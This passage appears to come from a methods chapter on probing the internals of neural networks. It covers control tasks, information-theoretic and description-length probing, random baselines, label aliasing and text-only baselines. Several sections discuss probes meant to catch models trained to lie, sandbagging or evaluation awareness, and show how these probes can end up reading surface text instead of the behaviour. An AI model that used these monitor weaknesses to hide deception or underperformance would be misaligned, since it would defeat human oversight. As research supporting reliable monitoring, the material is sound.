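Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. If it did, changing the activations should not affect it. They compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. With the random weights, control accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression.

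They also tested a method without a separate probe. It adds the word in question to the end of the sentence, places 200 trainable vectors in front, and takes the model's own next-token prediction as the label. The two comparisons disagree about this method:

| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Selectivity on trained GPT-2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 13.14% | 19.80 |
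| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 47.89% | 24.43 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 38.84% | 40.81 |

Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58% accuracy, so prompting learned almost nothing on the random network. By that standard, prompting contributes the least of its own among the three methods, even though it has the worst selectivity.

The objection is sound, but control tasks are still useful. Hewitt and Liang themselves described a probe's accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation. A control task measures how well a given probe can identify words from a given activation, which is what matters if the rival explanation is a lookup table. It is a poor basis for ranking probing methods in general.

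### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that extracts a variable and one that learns the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's average loss, the cross-entropy H_q, equals H(T | R) plus a term for the probe's own error. This term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can't be negative, so

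I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q

For a yes-or-no variable with an even split, H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the activation carries at least 0.4 bits of information about the variable. If a nonlinear probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, that lower bound rises to 0.8. The higher bound is closer to the true amount, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

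Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but most mechanistic explanations involve a different kind of claim. The data-processing inequality already implies that activations contain no more information than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that the activations of BERT, a Google language model, contain all of the sentence's information, assuming that different inputs never produce identical vectors. They acknowledge that the field therefore needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. An explanation in which a certain layer encodes the quotient linearly already specifies how easy the quotient is to extract, and a linear probe is the right test of that explanation.

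Pimentel and colleagues also propose an alternative to control tasks. A control function c leaves the labels alone and removes information from the activation. For example, it can replace BERT's vector for a word in context with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information that context adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Researchers estimate the information gain as the difference in loss between a probe trained on the model's activations and one trained on a control. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was positive in every language analysed, but BERT's activations contained at most 12% more information than the control. A word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone, so a probe for parts of speech is a weak test of what a model does with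 context.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They rearrange the same terms as

H_q = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

and conclude that a low loss can come either from an informative activation or from a small KL term, meaning that the probe has learned the task. But because the KL term can't be negative, learning can't push the loss below H(T | R). The equation shows that two activations with equal loss may differ in information. It doesn't show that a probe can predict unseen labels from an uninformative activation.

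They also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly the same criterion. If selectivity is measured with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, then, ignoring terms they consider irrelevant, the error in both criteria's estimates of the true information is the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks each word has one fixed label, so an activation that identifies the word determines the label. This dependence would also explain why control accuracy fell on the random GPT-2.

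The experiments are inconclusive. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and found rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They count this as strong agreement because the correlations were similar, from 0.06 to 0.18, between rankings that used the same criterion but measured it with accuracy in one case and cross-entropy in the other. But the correlations are weak in absolute terms, so the two criteria will often favour different probes.

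### Description length

A variable that a probe can learn from 50 examples is more accessible than one that needs 50,000, but mutual information does not capture this difference. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that Shannon's theory defines information in terms of the true distribution, so a sample of data adds no information.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the length of a message. A sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a good probe shortens the message. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also account for the probe itself.

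Their online code does this without sending any weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all n labels have arrived. With blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

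L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, and a probe learns a real variable quickly but a control task slowly:

| Labels | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Control: bits per label | Control: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
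| 201–400 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All 800 | | 290 | | 410 |

In the last block, both probes typically give the correct label a probability of about 87% (2 to the power −0.2). Comparing these final probes would show no difference between the tasks, but the control task takes 120 more bits because the probe learned it later. Without a probe, the message would take 800 bits.

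Voita and Titov found a case in ELMo where probe accuracy was misleading. On the word embeddings, below the first recurrent layer, their probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random tags. With the online code, the description length was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A different code, which directly includes the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results.

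Description length still depends on the type of probe, its training procedure and the number of examples, so comparisons should keep these fixed. A short description length also doesn't show that the regularity comes from the model. The regularity may already exist in the text, which text-only baselines can test.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights can have the same architecture as the trained one and receive the same inputs. Its activations then have the same number of entries, so a linear probe has the same number of weights on both networks. Because the random network has learned nothing from data, the gap between the two probe scores estimates how much training made the variable easier to decode. The random network's score is often high, because even random layers can help a probe, as they did in Alain and Bengio's digit classifier.

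Researchers need to specify which weights they randomised. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word representations and passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the result tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The random GPT-2 had random embeddings too, and its best probe reached only 47.89%. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates the contribution of the later layers, while randomising everything measures the effect of training as a whole.

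Description length can show a larger gap between trained and random layers than accuracy does. Voita and Titov also kept ELMo's embeddings and randomised the layers above. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer was 97.8% accurate when the layer was trained and 95.7% when it was random, but the online code needed 192,000 bits for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one. For types of phrase, accuracy was 86.4% with the trained layer and 77.6% with the random one, which needed nearly twice as many bits.

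### Why random features can be enough

Many interpretability methods assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim can be tested only if it specifies a model, location, variable and dataset. The strong version, that networks represent all their features this way, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is very hard to refute. A good mechanistic explanation avoids this problem by specifying all four details. Even then, a linear probe's success may be weak evidence of how the network organises its activations.

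Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that enough random features make any sufficiently smooth variable linearly decodable. A random feature is a fixed function of the input with random parameters, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. If the variable z is smooth enough, it equals a weighted average over all possible features:

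z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ_ω(x)

Here ω stands for a feature's parameters, ψ_ω(x) for its value on input x, and β(ω) for its weight. A network with d random features contains a random sample of these features. A linear readout can average over the sample using the weights β(ω), much as a poll estimates a national average from a few thousand people. The readout's expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

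More exactly, suppose that no feature exceeds K in size and that the average of β² is at most R² for each variable. For k variables, a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε then exists with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

With one variable, K = 1, R = 3, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,800 features. A variable that changes more abruptly with the input has a larger R and needs more features. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and a probe still needs enough training examples to find them.

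A probe can therefore be highly accurate on networks with very different activations. Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of a set of variables if its activations are a linear function of those variables plus a comparatively small remainder. At the other extreme, the activations mix many features, and the variables are linearly decodable but account for very little of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three more measurements to tell these cases apart.

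Reverse predictivity reverses the probe's regression by predicting the activation from the variables. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and two of them are the variables. A linear probe can recover both variables perfectly, but they explain only 2% of the activation's variance, which is the reverse R². Since r variables can explain at most the variance in the r directions where the activations vary most, Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the score by those directions' share of the total variance.

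Spectral concentration measures whether those r directions represent the variables. It rescales the activations to have the same variance along each direction, then computes the average share of this variance that a linear function of the variables explains.

In the transfer test, researchers train a probe under one condition and apply it under another, such as a new drawing style. If the network represents position the same way in both styles, the direction the probe learned in one should also predict position in the other.

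### Results in a simulation and in vision models

In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew points from a square and passed their two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine features and then a small network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout. Once an untrained network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could read both coordinates from it almost perfectly.

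At a width of 1,024 units, the probe's R² was 1.000 for every network, but the reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for those with random weights. Recovering a coordinate from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so the penalty pushes the coordinates towards high-variance directions. The other two measures separated the networks less sharply. Spectral concentration was 1.00 with weight decay and 0.71 with random weights. When the probe was trained on the middle of the square and tested on the outer part, its R² was 1.00 with weight decay and 0.89 with random weights.

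The main experiment on real models used drawings of four people and two animals, with 10,000 in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style. Twelve variables described the figures' positions. For DINOv3-B/16, an image transformer that trained without labels, the averages over both styles were:

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.188 | 0.023 |
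| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

All six image transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² than their random copies, so training did more than supply a rich set of features. But the positions still accounted for less than a third of the variance they could have. Among the three DINOv3 models, the largest had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257).

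A random baseline also needs its own tuning, because using the same fixed penalty as for the trained network can easily make the baseline's score too low. With the same fixed ridge penalty for both networks, the random network's probe scored 0.33. When cross-validation chose the penalty for each network, its score doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's score barely changed. The random activations had much less variance, so the fixed penalty shrank their probe's predictions much more.

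High scores on the new measures don't prove that a network has learned anything. On dSprites, a set of images of single shapes, the random DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one only 0.09, although the trained network had the better probe score (0.42 against 0.16). In such images, position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a network that hardly transforms its input can have a high reverse R². The transfer test also had an exception in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, where the correlation after a change of style was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones.

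Low scores rule out only a linear world model in the strict sense, where the chosen variables account for most of the variance. A direction with little variance can still matter to the computation. For example, an entry with a standard deviation of 0.01 and an output weight of 100 affects the output as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. The simulated networks without weight decay output both coordinates accurately, although about a fifth of the variance in their activations was not a linear function of the coordinates. In a language model, the residual stream carries many kinds of information at once, so a single intermediate variable will usually have a low reverse R² even if the explanation is correct.

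The measures also depend on how the researcher encodes the variable. If a Clock network arranges the numbers once around a circle, a linear regression from each number a to its point accounts for only about 30% of the points' variance, while a regression from the cosine and sine of the point's angle accounts for all of it. A low score for the number a would therefore result from the encoding and would not be evidence against the Clock explanation.

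For a single variable, the transfer test is usually the most useful of the three, because it doesn't require the variable to account for much of the variance. One such test is to run a quotient probe on a new prompt template, where it should do better than a probe trained on a random network.

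## Labels and text that give the probe its answer

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read the wrong quantity. If two quantities are aliased, such as the quotient and the answer in the digit task, it can be unclear which one the probe has learned. If the wording of a prompt gives the label away, the probe may have learned only the wording. Neither splitting the data by source nor choosing a simpler probe helps when the training and test sets share the same fault.

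### One probe, two labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a small game. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

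| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants to detect lies with a probe for the true bit, and trains it on ally trials because the model answers honestly there. On those trials the true bit equals the prescribed answer, so training a probe on either label gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

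On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's two scores relate. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a true bit of 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for the true bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the trials with a true bit of 0 are the positive ones, so the two scores swap places:

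AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The two lines add up to 1 because s₁ must be larger, smaller or equal. For example, if the trials with a true bit of 1 score −3 and −1, and those with a true bit of 0 score −2 and 2, the trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

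Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs. They ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. This low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because a probe on activations without any information about the bit would score about 0.5. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations.

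The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed training used 700 examples and ally training only about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers. More ally trials could not have shown which label the probe was reading, but they might have changed the direction it found. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input. It reached 1.000 by layer 4, early enough to make copying plausible.

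Aliasing alone doesn't determine which label a probe will follow on new data. In the same Gemma model, the ally-trained probes followed the true bit in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. Two other reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit, although their training labels were just as ambiguous. The Gemma result is also ambiguous in another way, because when a model always gives the prescribed answer, that answer is aliased with the model's own output.

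Partial aliasing, where two labels agree on most examples but not all, is more common. To get 25 examples on which the labels differ, a researcher needs about 500 in total if the labels agree on 95% of them, and 2,500 if they agree on 99%.

### A bit the model has to work out

To test whether the probe was reading a copy, Jayabahu removed the bit from the prompt. A new prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit depends on two facts, which queue is longer and whether the rule says "more" or "fewer". It has the same structure as the variable d in the toy network with two input bits, so no linear probe can compute it from these two facts alone.

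Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma-2-9B that had only been told to deceive rivals. At layers 8 and 16, linear probes decoded each of the two facts perfectly, but a mixed probe for the bit scored near chance, at 0.442 and 0.530. Its score rose to 1.000 in deeper layers. This pattern is good evidence against direct copying and would be expected if the model combines the two facts between those layers. But the model answered only about three quarters of the ally questions correctly, and three attempts to train a model with rewards to play this version failed.

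The same experiment shows that a held-out test can fail to detect aliasing. Jayabahu trained a probe only on prompts with the "more" rule, where the bit always matched which queue was longer. The probe scored 1.000 from layer 8 onwards on new examples with the same rule, but 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 on examples with the opposite rule.

Held-out templates expose a shortcut only if they break its correlation with the variable, so a new template that kept the "more" rule would not have exposed this one. Jayabahu included both rules in the training data, trained a probe on two of four templates, and tested it on the other two, which used different topics and wordings. At layer 28, the probe scored 0.984 on the new templates and 1.000 on new examples from the familiar ones. At layer 20, its score was 0.285 lower on the new templates than on the familiar ones.

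Wording can also make a probe's score vary with depth. Jayabahu trained probes to detect whether an instruction told the model to be honest or to deceive. Four of the five wordings of the instruction contained contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth avoided them. A probe trained on the first four scored 0.404 on the fifth at layer 8, but 0.991 at layer 24. A researcher who had tested only the first four wordings would have placed the variable much too early in the network.

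### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare probes across prompts or models must either train a new probe for each condition or keep one probe fixed. Jayabahu compared the two procedures on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of an instruction about how to answer rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials with a reference version and kept it fixed. For each of the other 14 versions, Jayabahu also trained a new probe on that version's ally trials.

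On rival trials, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

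Refitting shows what a new probe learns from each condition's data, while freezing shows whether a direction learned in one condition still separates the variable's values in another. Refitted scores may change because the activations changed or because the probe did, but a frozen probe's weights stay the same. The frozen probe is therefore the right test of whether a model stores a variable along the same direction in every condition.

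A frozen probe can also fail when the variable is still decodable. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on the game with the stated bit, then applied them without retraining to the version with the queues. On the reward-trained Gemma, their score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the queue version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting both scores helps readers avoid concluding that a variable is missing when only its direction has changed.

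Frozen probes can still work after a model's representations have rotated considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on one prompt collection changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. A direction rotated by 35° still has 82% of its length along the original direction.

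### Clues in the visible text

A language model's prompt or output often reveals what a probe is supposed to detect. For example, a model instructed in its prompt to fail a test on purpose may also discuss the plan while it reasons. A probe trained on such examples can succeed by detecting the instruction or the discussion.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 study, measured this effect for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave evidence of the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

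If filtering only drops the activations at the tokens that give the probe its answer, later positions may still carry the information, because attention has copied it there. Deleting the text and rerunning the model prevents this, but it may also remove the behaviour being studied.

The study therefore also trained models to show a behaviour without stating it. For bias, the probes' score fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.58 on these models. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is practically chance. The extra training may have caused some of the drop by moving the relevant directions. But together with the filtering results, the drop is strong evidence that visible text accounted for much of the original performance.

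*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. As in Jayabahu's game, a score that low means that the ranking is reversed, not that information is missing. The remaining words may have been associated with the opposite label. The result shows that the probes depended on the removed words, but not that the activations contain nothing else about intent.

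### Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the probe's labels and train-test split. Researchers usually use logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count how often each word occurs in a text and give more weight to words that are rare across the collection. Adding word pairs or short sequences of characters makes this baseline stronger.

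*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows why chance is a poor substitute for this baseline. It trained probes to identify the emotion in short descriptions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points above chance but only 9 points above the text classifier. Shuffling the labels doesn't show how well the text alone predicts them, because it breaks the link between words and labels along with every other link. A control task that assigns each word one random label doesn't show this either, because it measures what the probe can memorise.

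A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. For sentiment, a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.83 and a method based on activations scored 0.97. The paper attributes this gap to meanings that depend on word combinations, such as "not bad". Its baseline included word pairs, so it could have learned "not bad", but not a negation several words away from the word it modifies.

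The baseline should also be given all the text that could have influenced the activation. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a text classifier only modestly before a model reasoned about its decision, and by much more afterwards. But that classifier was trained on the prompt, while a probe applied after the reasoning also benefits from what the model has written. Measuring how much of the gain this explains requires a classifier that is also given the reasoning. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) made this kind of comparison for types of reasoning step, training text classifiers on the same spans of text as the probes. The probes did better overall, but not for steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce these with stock phrases.

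### Matched pairs and crossed designs

A probe's advantage over a text classifier depends on the test set. Tsatsos trained and tested probes on XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each test set paired a type of prompt missing from the training data with its counterpart. The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other collections, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

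Matched pairs extend this idea by holding everything constant except the variable being probed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares each attack on a model with a clean twin, so the probe can't use anything the two share to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, where one prompt presented a task as a test and the other presented it as a user's request. This rules out many shortcuts, but a probe could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart by detecting words such as "benchmark".

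When a known cue usually accompanies the variable, a researcher can use data in which every value of the cue occurs with every value of the variable. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Test questions tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and users' requests don't. Devbunova added conversational prompts from a test set and had another model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

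| Prompts | Trained on ordinary contrast | Trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe almost always classified requests by their format. Prompt length did not cause this, because Devbunova had matched it between the two training sets. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their format also had almost no effect. Some rewritten questions had accidentally included an answer, which partly hid the problem. Before Devbunova removed those answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests.

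The second probe's success is less conclusive. It was tested on the same four types of prompt it was trained on, and a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can assign any labels to four well-separated groups, so it may have learned only to recognise each source. Trying it on a new set of conversational test questions would show whether it had learned anything more general.

### When subtracting the baseline goes wrong

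Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's can be a very poor way to measure the model's contribution. He studied probes meant to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, by separating them from reference questions that it hasn't seen. Such a probe can also succeed just because the two sets differ as text.

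Braun's text baseline combined average token embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and how well a different model predicted the text. It separated the two sets in WikiMIA, a test collection divided by date, with about 86% accuracy. Its accuracy was 49% to 52% on two sources where both sets came from the same collection, and about 51% on a benchmark that researchers had split at random before training a model on one half.

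He then simulated activations without any trace of memorised questions. A test based on the probe's lead over the baseline gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features and the same number of examples, the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe's lead grew even though the activations had not changed.

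Braun's solution compares layers with each other. If Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l, T is the baseline's accuracy, and the weights wₗ add up to zero, then

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − T) = Σ wₗAₗ − T Σ wₗ = Σ wₗAₗ

and the baseline cancels. But the ease of separating two texts also varies with depth, so Braun had to estimate that pattern from two halves of the reference set and subtract it. In four tests on models that had been deliberately trained on benchmark questions, this estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution he was testing against. Including its uncertainty raised the one promising p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion from it. Building sets that a text classifier can't separate is therefore much safer than correcting for the difference afterwards.

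### Removing cues that can be measured

Some cues are impossible to balance in advance but easy to measure. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, probed five speech models for a speaker's emotion, which often goes along with simple properties of the recording such as its loudness. They first checked how well a classifier could identify the emotion from these acoustic measurements alone. Then they removed whatever the measurements could predict from the activations:

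r = h − (Bc + k)

Here c contains the measurements for a recording, and the matrix B and vector k come from a regression fitted to data from the training speakers. A new probe was then trained on the remainder r and tested on speakers not used in training.

Removing the cues in this way lowered accuracy by 4 to 26 points, depending on the model and the set of recordings. Removing 20 measurements with a stronger, non-linear method still left accuracy between 35% and 75%, with chance at 25%. Making all the recordings equally loud and running the models again changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. The measured cues therefore explain part of the probes' success, and unmeasured cues could explain more.

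The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. If angry people really do speak louder, removing everything related to loudness removes some information about anger. The remaining accuracy is better evidence than the drop, because it shows how well the probe does without the measured cues.

### Variables that the model computes from the text

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. This rule is too strict for testing a mechanistic explanation, though it is sensible for deciding whether a probe is worth using as a monitor.

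Because the input determines every intermediate variable, a text classifier powerful enough to do division would predict the quotient perfectly. That would not be evidence against the model computing the quotient too. The baseline's score depends on how hard the variable is for that type of classifier to predict. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that no simple function recover the variable directly from the input. This makes sense for a claim about a world model, but many correct explanations involve simpler variables.

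Suppose the proposed explanation is that a model refuses requests because an early layer detects alarming words. A word-count classifier should then predict the variable about as well as a probe does. But the same result would be expected if the activations merely preserved the words, so the probe's accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations. Prompts such as the one about the Python process are more informative because they show whether the probe's output depends on the words or the actual danger.

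The same result can therefore count against a probe as a monitor but support an explanation of the model. Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms on harmless prompts, which Tsatsos takes to mean that they partly respond to the appearance of harm. If the explanation is that the model itself responds to that appearance, the variable it proposes should be high on those prompts. However, the probes were trained on only 450 prompts, so the false alarms may come from their training rather than from the model.

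## What it means when the probe disagrees

A probe's predictions can differ from an explanation's values because the explanation is wrong, but also because the model made a mistake, because it represents the variable in another form or at another place, or because the probe was trained on too few examples. You can't tell these causes apart from the score alone, but you can test for each one separately.

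### Finding the cause of a low score

Whether a score is low depends on what score was possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score S with two reference points. The floor F is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling C is the best possible score given the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

U = (S − F) / (C − F)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of differing reliability, and probed for the total weight that the studies deserved. On a second kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but U went from 0.78 to 0.82 because the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The lower R² therefore doesn't indicate a worse representation. The new data contained less information about the variable, and the probe recovered about the same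 share of it. The ceiling can't fall for a variable that a program computes from the prompt, since it is always 1.

If the score is still low by this standard, a researcher can run these tests in order:

| Step | Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty files or labels | Probe an easy variable on the same rows | The easy variable scores badly too |
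| 2 | Model error | Score the probe separately on prompts the model got right and wrong | The probe's misses match the model's wrong answers |
| 3 | Too little data | Train on a quarter, half and all of the examples | The score is still rising |
| 4 | Wrong place | Probe other layers and positions | A high score elsewhere |
| 5 | Another form | Relabel the variable, then try a hidden layer | A high score with the new labels or the larger probe |
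| 6 | Wrong explanation | Probe the same place for a rival explanation's variables | The rival's variables score high |

The first three steps need only the saved files. The last three involve trying many combinations, and one may score well by luck, so the researcher should confirm any success on new examples.

Model errors are easy to miss as a cause of disagreement because the explanation assigns the correct value to every prompt. Suppose a model gives 14 instead of 15 as digit 0 of 255 in base 16, and the probe reads a quotient of 254 where the explanation predicts 255. The probe's reading matches the model's actual answer, since 254 mod 16 is 14. One such match could be luck, but if most of the model's wrong answers follow from the probe's readings in this way, the probe is probably reading the model's own mistaken quotient, and the explanation may still be right about the method.

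For step 3, suppose accuracy is 60% with 500 training examples, 68% with 1,000 and 75% with 2,000. Accuracy is still rising by 7 or 8 points each time the training set doubles, so 75% is only a lower bound on the accuracy a linear probe could reach with more data.

An explanation may predict that a probe will score low at some places in the network. For example, the state-tracking algorithms that Li, Guo and Andreas compared predict low scores in early layers. A low score where the explanation predicts one supports the explanation.

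In step 5, relabelling should come before adding a hidden layer to the probe. A probe with a hidden layer may compute the variable itself, so its success wouldn't show which form of the variable the model uses.

A low score counts most against an explanation when a variable from a rival explanation scores high at the same place, with the same probe and the same amount of data. In the network that computes a² − b², linear probes recover a² perfectly but don't recover a + b at all. The success on a² also shows that the files were sound and that the probe could recover something at that position.

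### Othello and the wrong labels

The best-known case of a misleading low score comes from the board game Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a board. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version. Memorised games couldn't explain the synthetic version's low error rate, because a network trained without any games starting with one of the four possible opening moves still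 had an error rate of 0.02%.

Their hypothesis was that the network keeps track of the board. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and these were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Random weights | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

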